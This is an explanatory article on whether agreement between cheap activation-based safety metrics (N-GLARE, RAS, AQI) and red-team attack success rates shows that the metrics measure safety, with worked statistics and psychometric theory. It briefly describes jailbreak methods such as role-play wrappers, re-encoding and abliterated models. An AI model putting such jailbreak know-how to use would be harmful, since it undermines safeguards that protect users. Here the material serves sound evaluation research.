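# What rank agreement between cheap safety proxies and red teaming does and does not establish

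## Internal safety metrics, red teaming and rank correlation

An internal safety metric is a number that researchers compute from the activity inside a language model, without having it generate text, and offer as an estimate of how safe the model is. The usual way to test safety is red teaming, in which testers send the model prompts meant to draw out harmful text and count how often they succeed. Red teaming is slow and expensive, and internal metrics are cheap, so several research groups have proposed them as substitutes. Their main evidence is usually a rank correlation. They score a few dozen models both ways and report that the two scores put the models in nearly the same order.

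Psychologists have argued for most of a century about what this kind of agreement shows, because tests of intelligence or anxiety raise the same problem. Much of the vocabulary for judging internal metrics comes from psychology.

### Activations and attack success

A language model receives text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, drawing on the positions before it. These intermediate vectors are called activations, and there is one for each layer and token position. After the last layer, the model picks the next token. Writing a 300-token answer therefore takes about 300 passes through the layers, while reading a prompt takes only one.

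Different kinds of prompts tend to produce activations in different regions of a model's activation space, and a researcher can score the model on how well they separate. Suppose she runs 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests through a model and records the activation at the last token of each, in one middle layer. The difference between the average harmless vector and the average harmful vector gives a direction, and she projects each request's activation onto it. If a single cut-off along that direction puts 93 percent of the requests on the correct side, the model's score is 0.93.

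The last step matters because a direction found this way is usually specific to one model, as Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *N-GLARE*, and two models may not even have vectors of the same length. A model-level score needs a unit that means the same thing for every model, such as a share between 0 and 1. Real metrics are more elaborate, but they also reduce many activations to one number per model.

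A red-team test has an attack prompt, a response and a judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms precisely for jailbreaking, an attack that tries to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Testers start from base prompts, which are plain harmful requests. A jailbreak transforms the base prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the response with agreement, or by re-encoding the text. The model responds, and the judge marks the response 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The judge may be a person, a second language model, or a program that looks for certain strings of words. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts marked 1, and the red-team score is usually one minus the ASR, so higher means safer.

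A modest hypothetical red-teaming run with 100 base prompts, 20 attack methods and 300 tokens per answer would produce 2,000 answers, or 600,000 tokens, and require 2,000 judgments for each model. Computing the 0.93 above took 200 passes and no judge. Lin and colleagues, who worked with more than 40 models and 20 red-teaming strategies, report that their own metric uses less than 1 percent of the tokens and running time that red teaming does. A developer who trains a model for weeks and saves a copy every few hours could therefore score every copy.

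Cost is one of their motives, but they also object that red teaming shows what a model does and not why. A refusal may come from brittle pattern matching rather than a robust representation of harm. This objection is a little awkward given their evidence, because perfect agreement with red teaming would be disappointing for a metric meant to detect something red teaming misses.

### Two coefficients, worked by hand

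Rank correlations ignore the scores themselves and compare only the orders. Here are five invented models, with rank 1 for the safest.

| Model | Internal metric | Metric rank | ASR | Red-team score | Red-team rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 1 | 12% | 0.88 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0.74 | 2 | 7% | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.62 | 3 | 30% | 0.70 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.55 | 4 | 48% | 0.52 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
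| E | 0.40 | 5 | 39% | 0.61 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rho starts from the differences between the two ranks. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 4, and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Kendall's tau compares how two measures order each pair of models. A pair is concordant if both measures rank the same model higher, and discordant if they rank different models higher. Five models make ten pairs, of which two (A and B, D and E) are discordant and eight are concordant. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 here.

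Both coefficients run from −1, for exactly reversed orders, to 1, for identical ones, but the same data here give a rho of 0.8 and a tau of 0.6, so a rho from one paper can't be compared directly with a tau from another. The two also weigh disagreements differently. Suppose red teaming had put A third, B first and C second, and had agreed with the metric on D and E. Two pairs would still be discordant, so tau would stay at 0.6. Rho would fall to 0.7, because it squares the differences in rank, and one difference of two places therefore counts more than two differences of one place.

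Neither coefficient measures how safe the models are. Halving every red-team score in the table would leave both coefficients unchanged, even though attacks would then succeed more than half the time against even the best model.

### What the argument leaves out

The case for an internal metric often comes down to something like this:

1. The metric and red teaming rank many models alike.
2. Red teaming measures safety.
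3. So the metric measures safety.

The conclusion does not follow, because two measures can correlate perfectly without measuring the same thing. In his 2003 doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, the psychometrician Denny Borsboom imagines someone who records the loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning. The two sets of readings would probably correlate perfectly, since both depend on how far away and how violent the discharge is. The microphone would be an excellent proxy for finding out about the lightning, but it would still measure thunder.

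The gap is wider for safety metrics because red teaming is an imperfect measure of safety. Suppose a red-team score R equals 0.8S + 0.6Z, where S is a model's true safety, Z is an unrelated trait, and both have variance 1. This is a respectable test, since R has a Pearson correlation of 0.8 with true safety. But a metric that tracks Z perfectly and S not at all would still have a correlation of 0.6 with R. If the variables follow a normal distribution, this corresponds to a Spearman's rho of about 0.58, which an author might well report as agreement.

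Stronger agreement leaves less room for this. If the test R correlates 0.8 with safety S, and the metric correlates r with R, then the metric's correlation with S must lie within 0.6√(1 − r²) of 0.8r. At r = 0.9 the range is 0.46 to 0.98, so the metric must have some relation to safety. If the test correlates only 0.5 with safety, the range at r = 0.9 is 0.07 to 0.83. The conclusion therefore depends on the correlation between R and S, which nobody can compute directly because nobody has measurements of S.

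The argument therefore needs at least two more premises, and even a high rank correlation does not establish either. The first is that the metric and the red-team score agree because both reflect safety, rather than the models' size, their training recipe or the judge's biases. The second is that the agreement will hold for other models, since people want such a metric for models that nobody has red-teamed yet.

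### Prediction, replacement, measurement

People who say that a metric "works" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the metric predicts a red-team ranking. One can test it by computing the metric on new models, red-teaming them, and comparing the rankings, without any theory of safety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the starting point for most later discussion, describes a hypothetical test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. As long as the tester claims only that X predicts sweating, the coefficient and a description of the conditions are enough. Asking whether the result has another interpretation makes sense only once the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, because until then nobody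 has interpreted it.

A claim that the metric can replace red teaming has to specify the decision, because the same rho of 0.8 can be enough for one decision and not for another. In the table above, a developer who wants to discard the two worst of five models can use the metric and skip the attacks, since both measures pick D and E, though they disagree about which is worse. A developer who wants to ship the single safest model would choose A by the metric and B by red teaming, so relying on the metric means accepting an ASR of 12 percent when 7 percent was available. A developer whose policy allows release only below an ASR of 10 percent can't use the metric's ranking to decide, because ranks don't show the ASR. For open-ended substitution, Cronbach and Meehl thought a new test could inherit what is known about an old one only if the two shared almost everything they reliably measured.

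The most ambitious claim is that the metric measures the property that makes models safe. If true, this would justify trusting the metric where it disagrees with red teaming or where no red-team result exists. The claim is logically independent of the more modest one that the metric predicts red-team rankings. A metric could measure safety well but agree poorly with a bad red team. It could also predict red-team rankings for years by tracking something else that correlates with safety in the models of that period.

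### Two accounts of validity

Psychologists call the evidence behind a measurement claim construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. If everyone accepts a criterion, such as job performance, a tester only needs to correlate the test with it. Construct validation is needed when no available criterion is fully adequate, which is surely true of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, and that researchers increasingly dispute this.

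Without an accepted criterion, we can't treat the red-team score as the standard for judging the proxy. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a tester who takes counting the dots in a test figure as a sign of rigidity and uses a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. The psychiatrist rated an easygoing patient "rigid" partly because the patient had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which may be no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots. If the test and the rating agree, we can conclude that they share some common factor, but the agreement alone doesn't show what that factor is.

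This gives defenders of internal metrics some support, because a test can turn out better than the criterion first used to justify it. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hot, but nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. That change took more evidence than agreement with touch. Observers agreed on the readings, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, the pressure of a gas rose almost in a straight line with the reading, and eventually the kinetic theory explained why.

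Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs. A test gains support as its results match the network's predictions, including predictions that two things will be unrelated. In their anxiety example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes it fairly safe to reject the rival idea that X measures academic ambition. A network for model safety might predict that a metric rises after safety training, falls when someone removes the effects of that training, and stays the same when the model only becomes more fluent. This network would have few connections, and researchers would disagree about what they should be.

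Forty years later the psychologist Samuel Messick widened the idea. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* defines validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of scores, not as a property of the test itself. He says an assessment can fail in two ways. It may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as a metric would if it responded to crude requests for weapons but not to subtler ones. Or it may pick up variation unrelated to the construct, as a metric would if it shifted with the formatting of the prompt. In his view, every assessment has both flaws to some extent, and a simple correlation with a criterion is not enough to show that they are small.

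Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is therefore a property of the test, whether or not anyone has good evidence for it. Gathering that evidence is a separate activity, validation. In his dissertation, Borsboom mocks the interpretation-based view with a test that only asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation "these scores measure nothing" has excellent support, so it is valid on that view, even though the test is worthless. He also argues that correlating with an attribute does not make a test a measure of it. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but weighing someone does not measure their height.

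The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet than it looks. Borsboom treats socioeconomic status as something researchers construct by adding up income, education and neighborhood, and he would call the result an index, not a measurement. Convention and usefulness determine which components belong in it. A red-team score that averages over 20 attack methods and a dozen kinds of harm may well be an index too. If there is no single property behind the score, then "the metric measures safety" is false however well the rankings agree, and the defender would do better to defend the metric as a predictor.

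The two accounts differ in principle but lead to similar research in practice. Messick thinks that experimental manipulations and direct study of the processes behind a response probably reveal more about what scores mean than the usual correlations with other measures. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to concentrate on the processes through which the attribute affects the score. For judging internal metrics, it seems best to state the claim as the causal account does, because that version is more precise, and to look for the kinds of evidence that Cronbach, Meehl and Messick list.

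The two accounts can still disagree about a particular metric. Suppose safety training makes a model resist attacks and also leaves a trace in its activations that plays no part in the resistance. A metric that responds to the trace would rise with safety training and would rank models much as red teaming does. On the older account, the metric would gain support until some prediction failed. On the causal account, it was never a valid measure of resistance, because it responds to the trace and not to the resistance. Researchers can try to find out which kind of metric they have, since they can alter a model's activations in ways that psychologists cannot alter a person's thoughts. For example, they could erase the trace and run the attacks again.

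## How three internal metrics are computed and what agreement they report

N-GLARE, a method from Lin and colleagues, follows a model's activations through a conversation and measures how they move away from ordinary talk. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a modified model's activations with a direction taken from the original model and converts the result into a Refusal Alignment Score. *Beyond Refusals* (Borah, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) computes an Alignment Quality Index (AQI) from how far apart safe and unsafe text lie in a model's activation space.

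### Movement away from benign text

N-GLARE starts with four kinds of whole conversations. Benign conversations are ordinary ones. Jailbreak conversations are recorded multi-turn attacks that include replies attributed to the assistant. Ideal-refusal conversations keep the attacker's turns but replace the assistant's replies with a fixed refusal. Plain-query conversations openly and repeatedly ask the model the harmful request behind the jailbreak.

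Lin and colleagues run each conversation through the model under test and record the last token's activation at each point where the model's next reply would begin. They average the activations within three groups of layers (lower, middle and upper), so each conversation has one path through activation space per group. For a single prompt, which has no turns, they create a path by adding the text piece by piece. Because conversations differ in length, the researchers measure progress along each path as a fraction of its total length, from 0 to 1.

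They then use principal component analysis to find the few directions along which benign activations vary most. These directions, together with the benign average, define a benign subspace. Any activation is the sum of a part that lies in this subspace and a residual perpendicular to it.

The turning angle is the angle between the residual and the next step of the path. Suppose activations had only two coordinates and the benign ones all lay along the horizontal axis. An activation at (3, 2) would have the residual (0, 2), which points straight up. If the next activation is at (4, 3), the path has moved by (1, 1), and the turning angle is 45 degrees. An angle below 90 degrees means the conversation is moving the model's activations further from the benign ones, and an angle above 90 degrees means it is moving them back.

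To compare two kinds of conversation, Lin and colleagues cut the progress scale into slices and collect the turning angles in each slice. They compare the two distributions of angles, P and Q, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. In bits, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For example, with two bins split at 90 degrees, if 80 percent of the jailbreak angles in a slice and 20 percent of the benign angles fall below 90, the divergence is about 0.28. The Jensen-Shannon separability (JSS) of the two kinds of conversation is the sum of these divergences over the slices, averaged over the layer groups.

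The final score is the plain average of two ratios:

- The jailbreak-benign JSS divided by the plain-query-benign JSS. A value near 1 means that a disguised request moves the model off the benign path about as much as an open one does.
- The smallest jailbreak-refusal divergence in any slice divided by the largest. A low value means that the separation collapses somewhere along the conversation, which Lin and colleagues associate with a successful attack.

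For Llama-2-13b-chat the ratios are 1.42 and 0.74, so the score is 1.08. It has no fixed upper limit.

The ratio of smallest to largest divergence is harder to justify. Lin and colleagues take a large distance between the jailbreak and refusal paths as a sign that the model distinguishes accepting a request from refusing it. But a small distance could instead indicate safety, since a safe model under attack might already be in a state close to refusal. The ratio also doesn't measure how large the distance is. A model whose two paths differ by a negligible 0.02 in every slice gets a perfect 1, while a model whose divergence falls from 0.6 to 0.3 gets 0.5.

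### Alignment with the original model

RAS applies only to models that descend from the same original. Developers such as Meta and Google release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify, and people publish many variants of them. Some variants add a skill or a language, and others are "uncensored" or "abliterated". In an abliterated model, someone has deliberately weakened the internal representations behind refusal. Huang and colleagues assume that a variant's activation space keeps the original's coordinates, so a direction found in one can be used in the other.

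They use 11 harmless prompts, 11 harmful ones, and 11 jailbreaks that wrap the harmful requests in role-play, an academic pretext or coercion. In each layer of the original model, they define the refusal direction as the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, though they acknowledge that it may reflect the recognition of harm as much as the decision to refuse. They then choose a range of consecutive layers by hand, such as layers 22 to 30 for Llama, partly based on how well those layers separate some variants with known attack success rates.

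The raw score is an average of cosines, each of which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Huang and colleagues compute the cosine between the refusal direction and the variant's activation on each harmful prompt and average over prompts and layers. They do the same for the jailbreaks, then take the mean of the two averages. The original Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.283 on the harmful prompts and 0.193 on the jailbreaks, which gives a raw score of 0.238.

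Several more steps turn this into a score from 0 to 100. In the paper's worked example, the researchers removed refusal directions from the original Llama in eight rounds.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined alignment of the altered model | (−0.0901 − 0.1429) / 2 | −0.1165 |
| Drop from the original | 0.2380 + 0.1165 | 0.3545 |
| Drop relative to badly compromised variants | 0.3545 / 0.378 | 0.938 |
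| Correction for the model family | 0.938 × 0.9706 | 0.910 |
| Final score | 100 / (1 + e^(5 × (0.910 − 0.75))) | 31.0 |

The 0.378 is the median drop among Llama variants with an ASR of at least 80 percent. The 0.9706 adjusts for how steeply the ASR rises as the drop grows in the Llama family, compared with the other families. Both numbers come from a calibration set of 17 variants and the three original models. The score therefore depends partly on ASR data, the criterion it is compared against, but the researchers never use the ASR of the models they test it on.

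Calibration can't change the ranking within a family, because every step after the raw score preserves order, so that ranking depends only on the cosines. Across families, calibration determines which variant ranks higher. It also gives every original model the same score, 97.7, although harmful requests succeed 11 percent of the time against the original Llama and about 23 percent against the original Gemma and Qwen.

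### Distance between two clusters

AQI needs no reference model. Borah and colleagues assembled 5,000 harmless prompts from exam questions and 5,000 harmful ones from collections of toxic and dangerous requests. They combine a prompt with a completion, record the activations in every layer, and take a weighted average over the layers to get one vector per item. They train the weights in this average to push the safe and unsafe vectors apart, but don't change the model itself.

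The score combines two standard indices of how cleanly points form clusters. Call the number of items n, the distance between the centers of the safe and unsafe clusters D, and the sum of squared distances from each item to its own center W. The Xie-Beni index is

XBI = W / (nD²),

which is small when the clusters are tight and far apart. The Calinski-Harabasz index (CHI) divides the scatter between clusters by the scatter within them. For two clusters of equal size, the scatter between them is nD²/4, so

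CHI = (n − 2) × nD² / (4W).

By default, AQI is the average of 1/XBI and CHI. For example, if four items lie on a line, with the safe ones at 0 and 2 and the unsafe ones at 8 and 10, the centers are at 1 and 9. D² is then 64 and W is 4, so 1/XBI is 64, CHI is 32 and AQI is 48. Moving the unsafe items to 6 and 8 lowers 1/XBI to 36, CHI to 18 and AQI to 27.

CHI is half of 1/XBI in both cases because, with two equal clusters, CHI is always (n − 2)/4 times 1/XBI, as dividing the formulas shows. Unequal clusters change only the constant. Borah and colleagues present the indices as complementary, with XBI sensitive to local compactness and CHI to global separation. But as long as the only clusters are "safe" and "unsafe" and their sizes stay fixed, the composite ranks models exactly as either index would alone, whatever the weights.

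In the appendix of the June 2025 preprint, Borah and colleagues give a different formula, a weighted geometric mean of two factors, the ratio of CHI to a reference value and e^(−XBI). It would produce different scores but again the same ranking, since both factors rise when 1/XBI rises.

AQI is also only loosely an internal metric, because each item includes a completion that has to be written first. For a comparison of models in the preprint, Borah and colleagues have each model generate completions for 250 prompts before they extract the activations. Computing AQI can therefore require generating text, although it doesn't require judging that text.

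A more basic worry is that separation doesn't show which side a model favors. A model that distinguishes harmful requests perfectly and then complies with all of them could have an excellent AQI. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in LMs* (Agarwal, 2025) comes closer to measuring this. It probes 16 language models without labels, scores their "polar consistency" and a "contradiction index", and finds layers that either agree with both harmful and safe responses or disagree with both.

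### The agreement each group reports

Huang and colleagues report the clearest numbers. They tested 18 variants, six each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and used none of them for calibration. To obtain the ASR, they gave each variant harmful requests from the existing HEx-PHI benchmark and had a language model judge whether the answers complied. The ASR therefore measures compliance with plain requests, without jailbreaks, even though half of the raw RAS score comes from jailbreak prompts.

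| Variants | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (6) | 0.926 | 0.943 | 14 of 15 |
| Gemma (6) | 0.994 | 0.771 | 12 of 15 |
| Qwen (6) | 0.952 | 0.943 | 14 of 15 |
| All (18) | 0.934 | 0.851 | 127 of 153 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so it can be close to 1 even when some models are ranked in the wrong order. In the Gemma family, three pairs are in the wrong order despite a Pearson coefficient of 0.994. This can happen when the models fall into two distant groups, because the distance between the groups keeps the coefficient high even if the order within each group is wrong. The paper concludes that its evidence for precise rankings within a family is limited.

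The last row combines pairs within a family and pairs across families. RAS and the ASR agree on 40 of the 45 pairs within a family, or 89 percent. They agree on 87 of the 108 pairs across families, or 81 percent, and the ordering of these pairs depends heavily on calibration. Ignoring ties, the total of 127 agreements and 26 disagreements gives a Kendall's tau of 0.66.

The pooled Spearman correlation stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 when Huang and colleagues varied four calibration settings one at a time. They also built refusal directions for the original Llama from five sets of prompts, and the average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.94. This suggests that the direction depends little on the choice of prompts, but they did not repeat the ranking of variants with the new prompts.

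Lin and colleagues use a much broader criterion. They ran over 7,000 cases across 21 test protocols, most of which are named jailbreak methods, and averaged the results into one red-team score per model. They mention more than 40 models but tabulate 36. They measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which they plot for subsets of models but never state for the whole pool. They describe agreement as nearly perfect within selected subsets, with a "mild decrease" as the pool grows, and report p-values far below the usual thresholds.

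Small p-values don't establish close agreement here. With 36 models, a tau of 0.4 would already have a p-value below 0.001, even though the two measures would disagree about the order of 30 percent of pairs. The actual tau may well be higher, but readers can't tell from the text. Lin and colleagues also describe deriving and testing the two ratios as goals of one experiment, and they don't mention holding out any models for the test. If they settled on these ratios after seeing which ones agreed with red teaming, the agreement would look better than it would on new models.

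The N-GLARE paper gives exact figures for how well the metric agrees with itself. A smaller test ranked ten models using jailbreak conversations from different sources. Between those rankings, the average Spearman was 0.72 and the average tau was 0.54. Changing the source of the benign conversations gave 0.70 and 0.52. The paper calls this highly consistent, but a tau of 0.54 means that about 23 percent of model pairs switch order when one set of attacks replaces another. An evaluator's choice of conversations therefore affects which model looks safer.

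AQI has the least evidence of the three. Borah and colleagues report scores for four variants of Llama-2-Chat 7B on 500 pairs from their prompt collection. The criteria are G-Eval, in which GPT-4 grades answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a score from a language-model judge that compares answers.

| Variant | AQI | G-Eval | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training on OpenAssistant data | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
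| Reinforcement learning on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| The OpenAssistant model, tested with red-team prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

All three columns rank the rows in the same order, so Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau would both be 1. But the last row is the first model again with harder prompts, so there are only three different models, and two random orderings of three models match one time in six. The criterion also isn't an attack success rate, and a model could do better on it just by becoming more helpful.

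Borah and colleagues print a Pearson and a Spearman coefficient beside each row, with Spearman values from 0.73 to 0.84. A correlation needs several pairs of values, but each row has only one pair for AQI and a given criterion. They don't explain the coefficients, which may describe agreement across individual prompts within a row. If they do, they aren't evidence that AQI ranks models correctly.

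### What the savings leave out

The case for replacing red teaming depends on savings in tokens and running time as well as on agreement. When Lin and colleagues count tokens for N-GLARE, they treat a forward pass over an example as a single token, however long the conversation. For red teaming, they count all the tokens that the attacking model, the tested model and the judge produce. This difference in counting partly explains why they report a token figure of under 1 percent for N-GLARE. The savings in running time are more meaningful, but someone still had to create the recorded attacks.

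Huang and colleagues found that scoring five Llama variants with RAS was 3.2 times faster than testing their behavior, and that scoring five Gemma variants was 80.5 times faster. For a single Llama variant, scoring took 545 seconds and behavioral testing took 572. These times include setup, but not choosing layers by hand or measuring the ASRs of the original models and the calibration variants.

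According to the paper, a developer starting from nothing must add the missing tests. Its timings can be used to estimate roughly when RAS would start to save time. Testing the original Llama and its seven calibration variants at 572 seconds each takes about 4,580 seconds, on top of 455 seconds of setup. Each further variant then saves about 482 seconds, so RAS would start to save time at the eleventh such variant for Llama and, by the same arithmetic, at the seventh for Gemma and Qwen. It would therefore help someone who trains a model and stores hundreds of copies, but not someone who wants to compare five downloads.

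Borah and colleagues estimate that computing AQI for 256 prompt-completion pairs takes under two seconds on one high-end processor. This estimate excludes any time spent generating the completions.

### Which claims the authors make

Huang and colleagues claim the least. They say their results support using RAS to follow broad trends in the ASR, but not to reproduce its values or the exact rank of every model. They warn against reading RAS as a probability of safe behavior, and add that its speed does not make it a better measure of safety than the ASR. They claim that RAS is predictive among related models and can serve as a limited replacement, in that an evaluator can use it to decide which variants to put through a full behavioral test first.

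Even this limited use can go wrong. One calibration variant, Llama-3.1-8B-Lexi-Uncensored-V2, complied with 94 percent of harmful requests, yet its activations still aligned slightly with the refusal direction on plain harmful prompts. Applying the steps above to its published cosines gives a RAS of about 68. The same steps give about 35 for another uncensored variant, which had an ASR of 63 percent. An evaluator who tested only the variants below 50 would test the second model and skip the first, which is more compliant. Among the 18 test variants, the paper identifies Aion-RP-Llama-3.1-8B as another whose RAS is much higher than its behavior warrants. A Gemma variant trained on reasoning examples shows the reverse problem. It aligned less with the refusal direction than the original model did, but its ASR was 8 percent, compared with 23 percent for the original.

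Lin and colleagues make all three claims about N-GLARE. They claim prediction when they treat red teaming as the ground truth and say that N-GLARE reproduces its ordering. They claim replacement when they present N-GLARE as a way to remove the bottleneck of generating text, and measurement when they set out to find a metric that "reliably reflects a model's internal safety state". The rank agreement is mainly evidence for prediction. For measurement they have other evidence, including runs in which they fine-tuned a model toward and away from safety. They also found that, over the course of a conversation, the jailbreak-refusal separation correlates with the model's tendency to produce refusal words, at 0.54 to 0.70 depending on the layers. This suggests that part of N-GLARE tracks refusal, which is narrower than safety.

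Borah and colleagues make the most ambitious claim about measurement. They call internal structure, rather than behavior, "the true anchor of alignment fidelity", and they offer cases where AQI and the judges disagree as evidence that AQI detects what the judges miss. Yet they also say that AQI is "not a replacement for behavioral audits" and that a score of 0.70 in one architecture may not mean the same as 0.70 in another. AQI therefore can't be used to rank unrelated models unless someone calibrates the scores first.

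In one such case, adding phrases like "for educational use only" to harmful requests raised the G-Eval score from 0.32 to 0.81, but AQI only from 0.34 to 0.42. In another, further training on ordinary chat data lowered a model's AQI from 0.85 to 0.68, while G-Eval barely moved, from 0.83 to 0.82. Both results fit equally well with two explanations: AQI detects a hidden weakness, or it responds to something unrelated to safety, such as a change in how the model represents chat. Attacking the retrained model to see whether it had become easier to break would help decide between them.

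A third case is more awkward for AQI. When the sampling temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, making the model's choice of words more random, G-Eval fell from 0.82 to 0.42, but AQI fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. The paper counts this stability as a strength because the model's weights had not changed. But if the model gives more harmful answers at a higher temperature, people who use it at that temperature are less safe, and AQI barely shows it.

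## Reading the coefficient: precision, wrong orderings and measurement error

Huang and colleagues report a Spearman's rho of 0.851 for RAS, based on 18 models. Another 18 would have given a different number, so 0.851 is only an estimate of the correlation in some larger population of models, and it could be far off.

### How precise the coefficient is

The usual way to express this uncertainty is an interval that the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in 1925. When the true correlation is high, a sample value can't land far above it, because 1 is the limit, but it can land far below. Fisher's transformation removes most of this lopsidedness by stretching the scale near 1:

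z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

On the new scale the sampling error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. The 95 percent interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) converts its ends back into correlations.

For r = 0.8, z is 1.099. With 40 models, the standard error is 1/√37, or 0.164, so the interval on the z scale runs from 0.776 to 1.421. Converted back to r, the interval runs from 0.65 to 0.89. With 10 models, it runs from 0.34 to 0.95.

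This version is for Pearson's coefficient. Spearman's rho varies a little more from sample to sample. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) proposes multiplying the standard error by √(1 + r²/2), which makes it about 15 percent larger at r = 0.8.

| Independent models | Interval for a Pearson of 0.8 | Interval for a Spearman of 0.8 |
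|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.24 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

In simulations with a true Spearman correlation of 0.8, the adjusted interval contained the true value 95.5 to 95.8 percent of the time, compared with only 93 to 94 percent for an older formula. Bonett and Wright simulated no samples smaller than 20 cases, so the row for 10 models is rougher than the others. They calculated that an interval 0.2 wide around a Spearman correlation of 0.8 requires 72 independent cases, and one 0.1 wide requires 269. The RAS figures are based on 18 models, and Lin and colleagues tabulate 36.

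The formula assumes that some monotone change of scale would make both measures normal. Attack success rates can violate this assumption, since several models may share a rate of exactly zero. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) is reassuring here because its simulations include discrete as well as continuous data. It recommends Fisher's transformation because the transformation improved the intervals most where samples were small and correlations strong.

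Huang and colleagues used the bootstrap instead. They made 10,000 random draws of 18 models from their 18, allowing repeats, and computed rho for each draw. The interval for RAS is 0.64 to 0.94, while the adjusted Fisher formula gives 0.58 to 0.95. For the six Gemma variants alone, the bootstrap interval runs from 0.00 to 1.00, which covers every positive correlation. Both methods treat the models as independent, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs ignores the variants' shared lineage, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

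### How many pairs are in the wrong order

Kendall's tau translates directly into a rate of mistakes. If there are no ties, every pair of models is either concordant or discordant. Call the share of discordant pairs w. The share of concordant pairs is then 1 − w, and

τ = (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w, so w = (1 − τ)/2.

The tau of 0.66 for RAS therefore corresponds to a w of 17 percent. Someone who picks two of the 18 variants at random and uses RAS to judge which is safer will contradict the behavioral test about one time in six, compared with half the time if they tossed a coin. Tau is the fraction of the way from coin-tossing to perfect ordering, so RAS gets about two-thirds of the way.

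Tau also has a Fisher interval, with a standard error of √(0.437/(n − 4)). For 18 independent models and a tau of 0.66, the interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.81, so the share of pairs ordered wrongly in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 29 percent.

Spearman's rho can't be converted exactly in this way, but a good approximation exists if the measures are normal after some monotone change of scale. A rho of 0.7 then corresponds to about one pair in four in the wrong order, 0.8 to one in five, 0.9 to one in seven and 0.95 to one in ten. Most readers would guess lower rates from the coefficients.

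Neither coefficient shows where in the ranking the mistakes are. Suppose an internal metric ranks ten models from A (safest) to J (least safe), and we compare that ranking with two invented sets of red-team results.

| Model, in the metric's order | ASR, first case | ASR, second case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 2% |
| B | 6% | 4% |
| C | 4% | 6% |
| D | 2% | 9% |
| E | 15% | 15% |
| F | 25% | 25% |
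| G | 40% | 85% |
| H | 55% | 70% |
| I | 70% | 55% |
| J | 85% | 40% |

The metric reverses the order of the four safest models in the first case and of the four least safe in the second, and it ranks the other six correctly both times. Six of the 45 pairs are wrong in each case, so rho is 0.88 and tau is 0.73 in both. A paper that reported only these coefficients would not distinguish the two metrics. But a developer who releases model A gets, in the first case, a model that attackers break four and a half times as often as the safest one, and in the second case gets the safest model.

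Mistakes are also most likely near the top, because safe models have similar scores and small errors can reorder them. If two models have true ASRs of 2 and 4 percent and testers make 100 independent attempts on each, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than the true difference of 2 points. Some disagreements among the safest models therefore come from noise in the red teaming, and in those cases the metric may have the order right.

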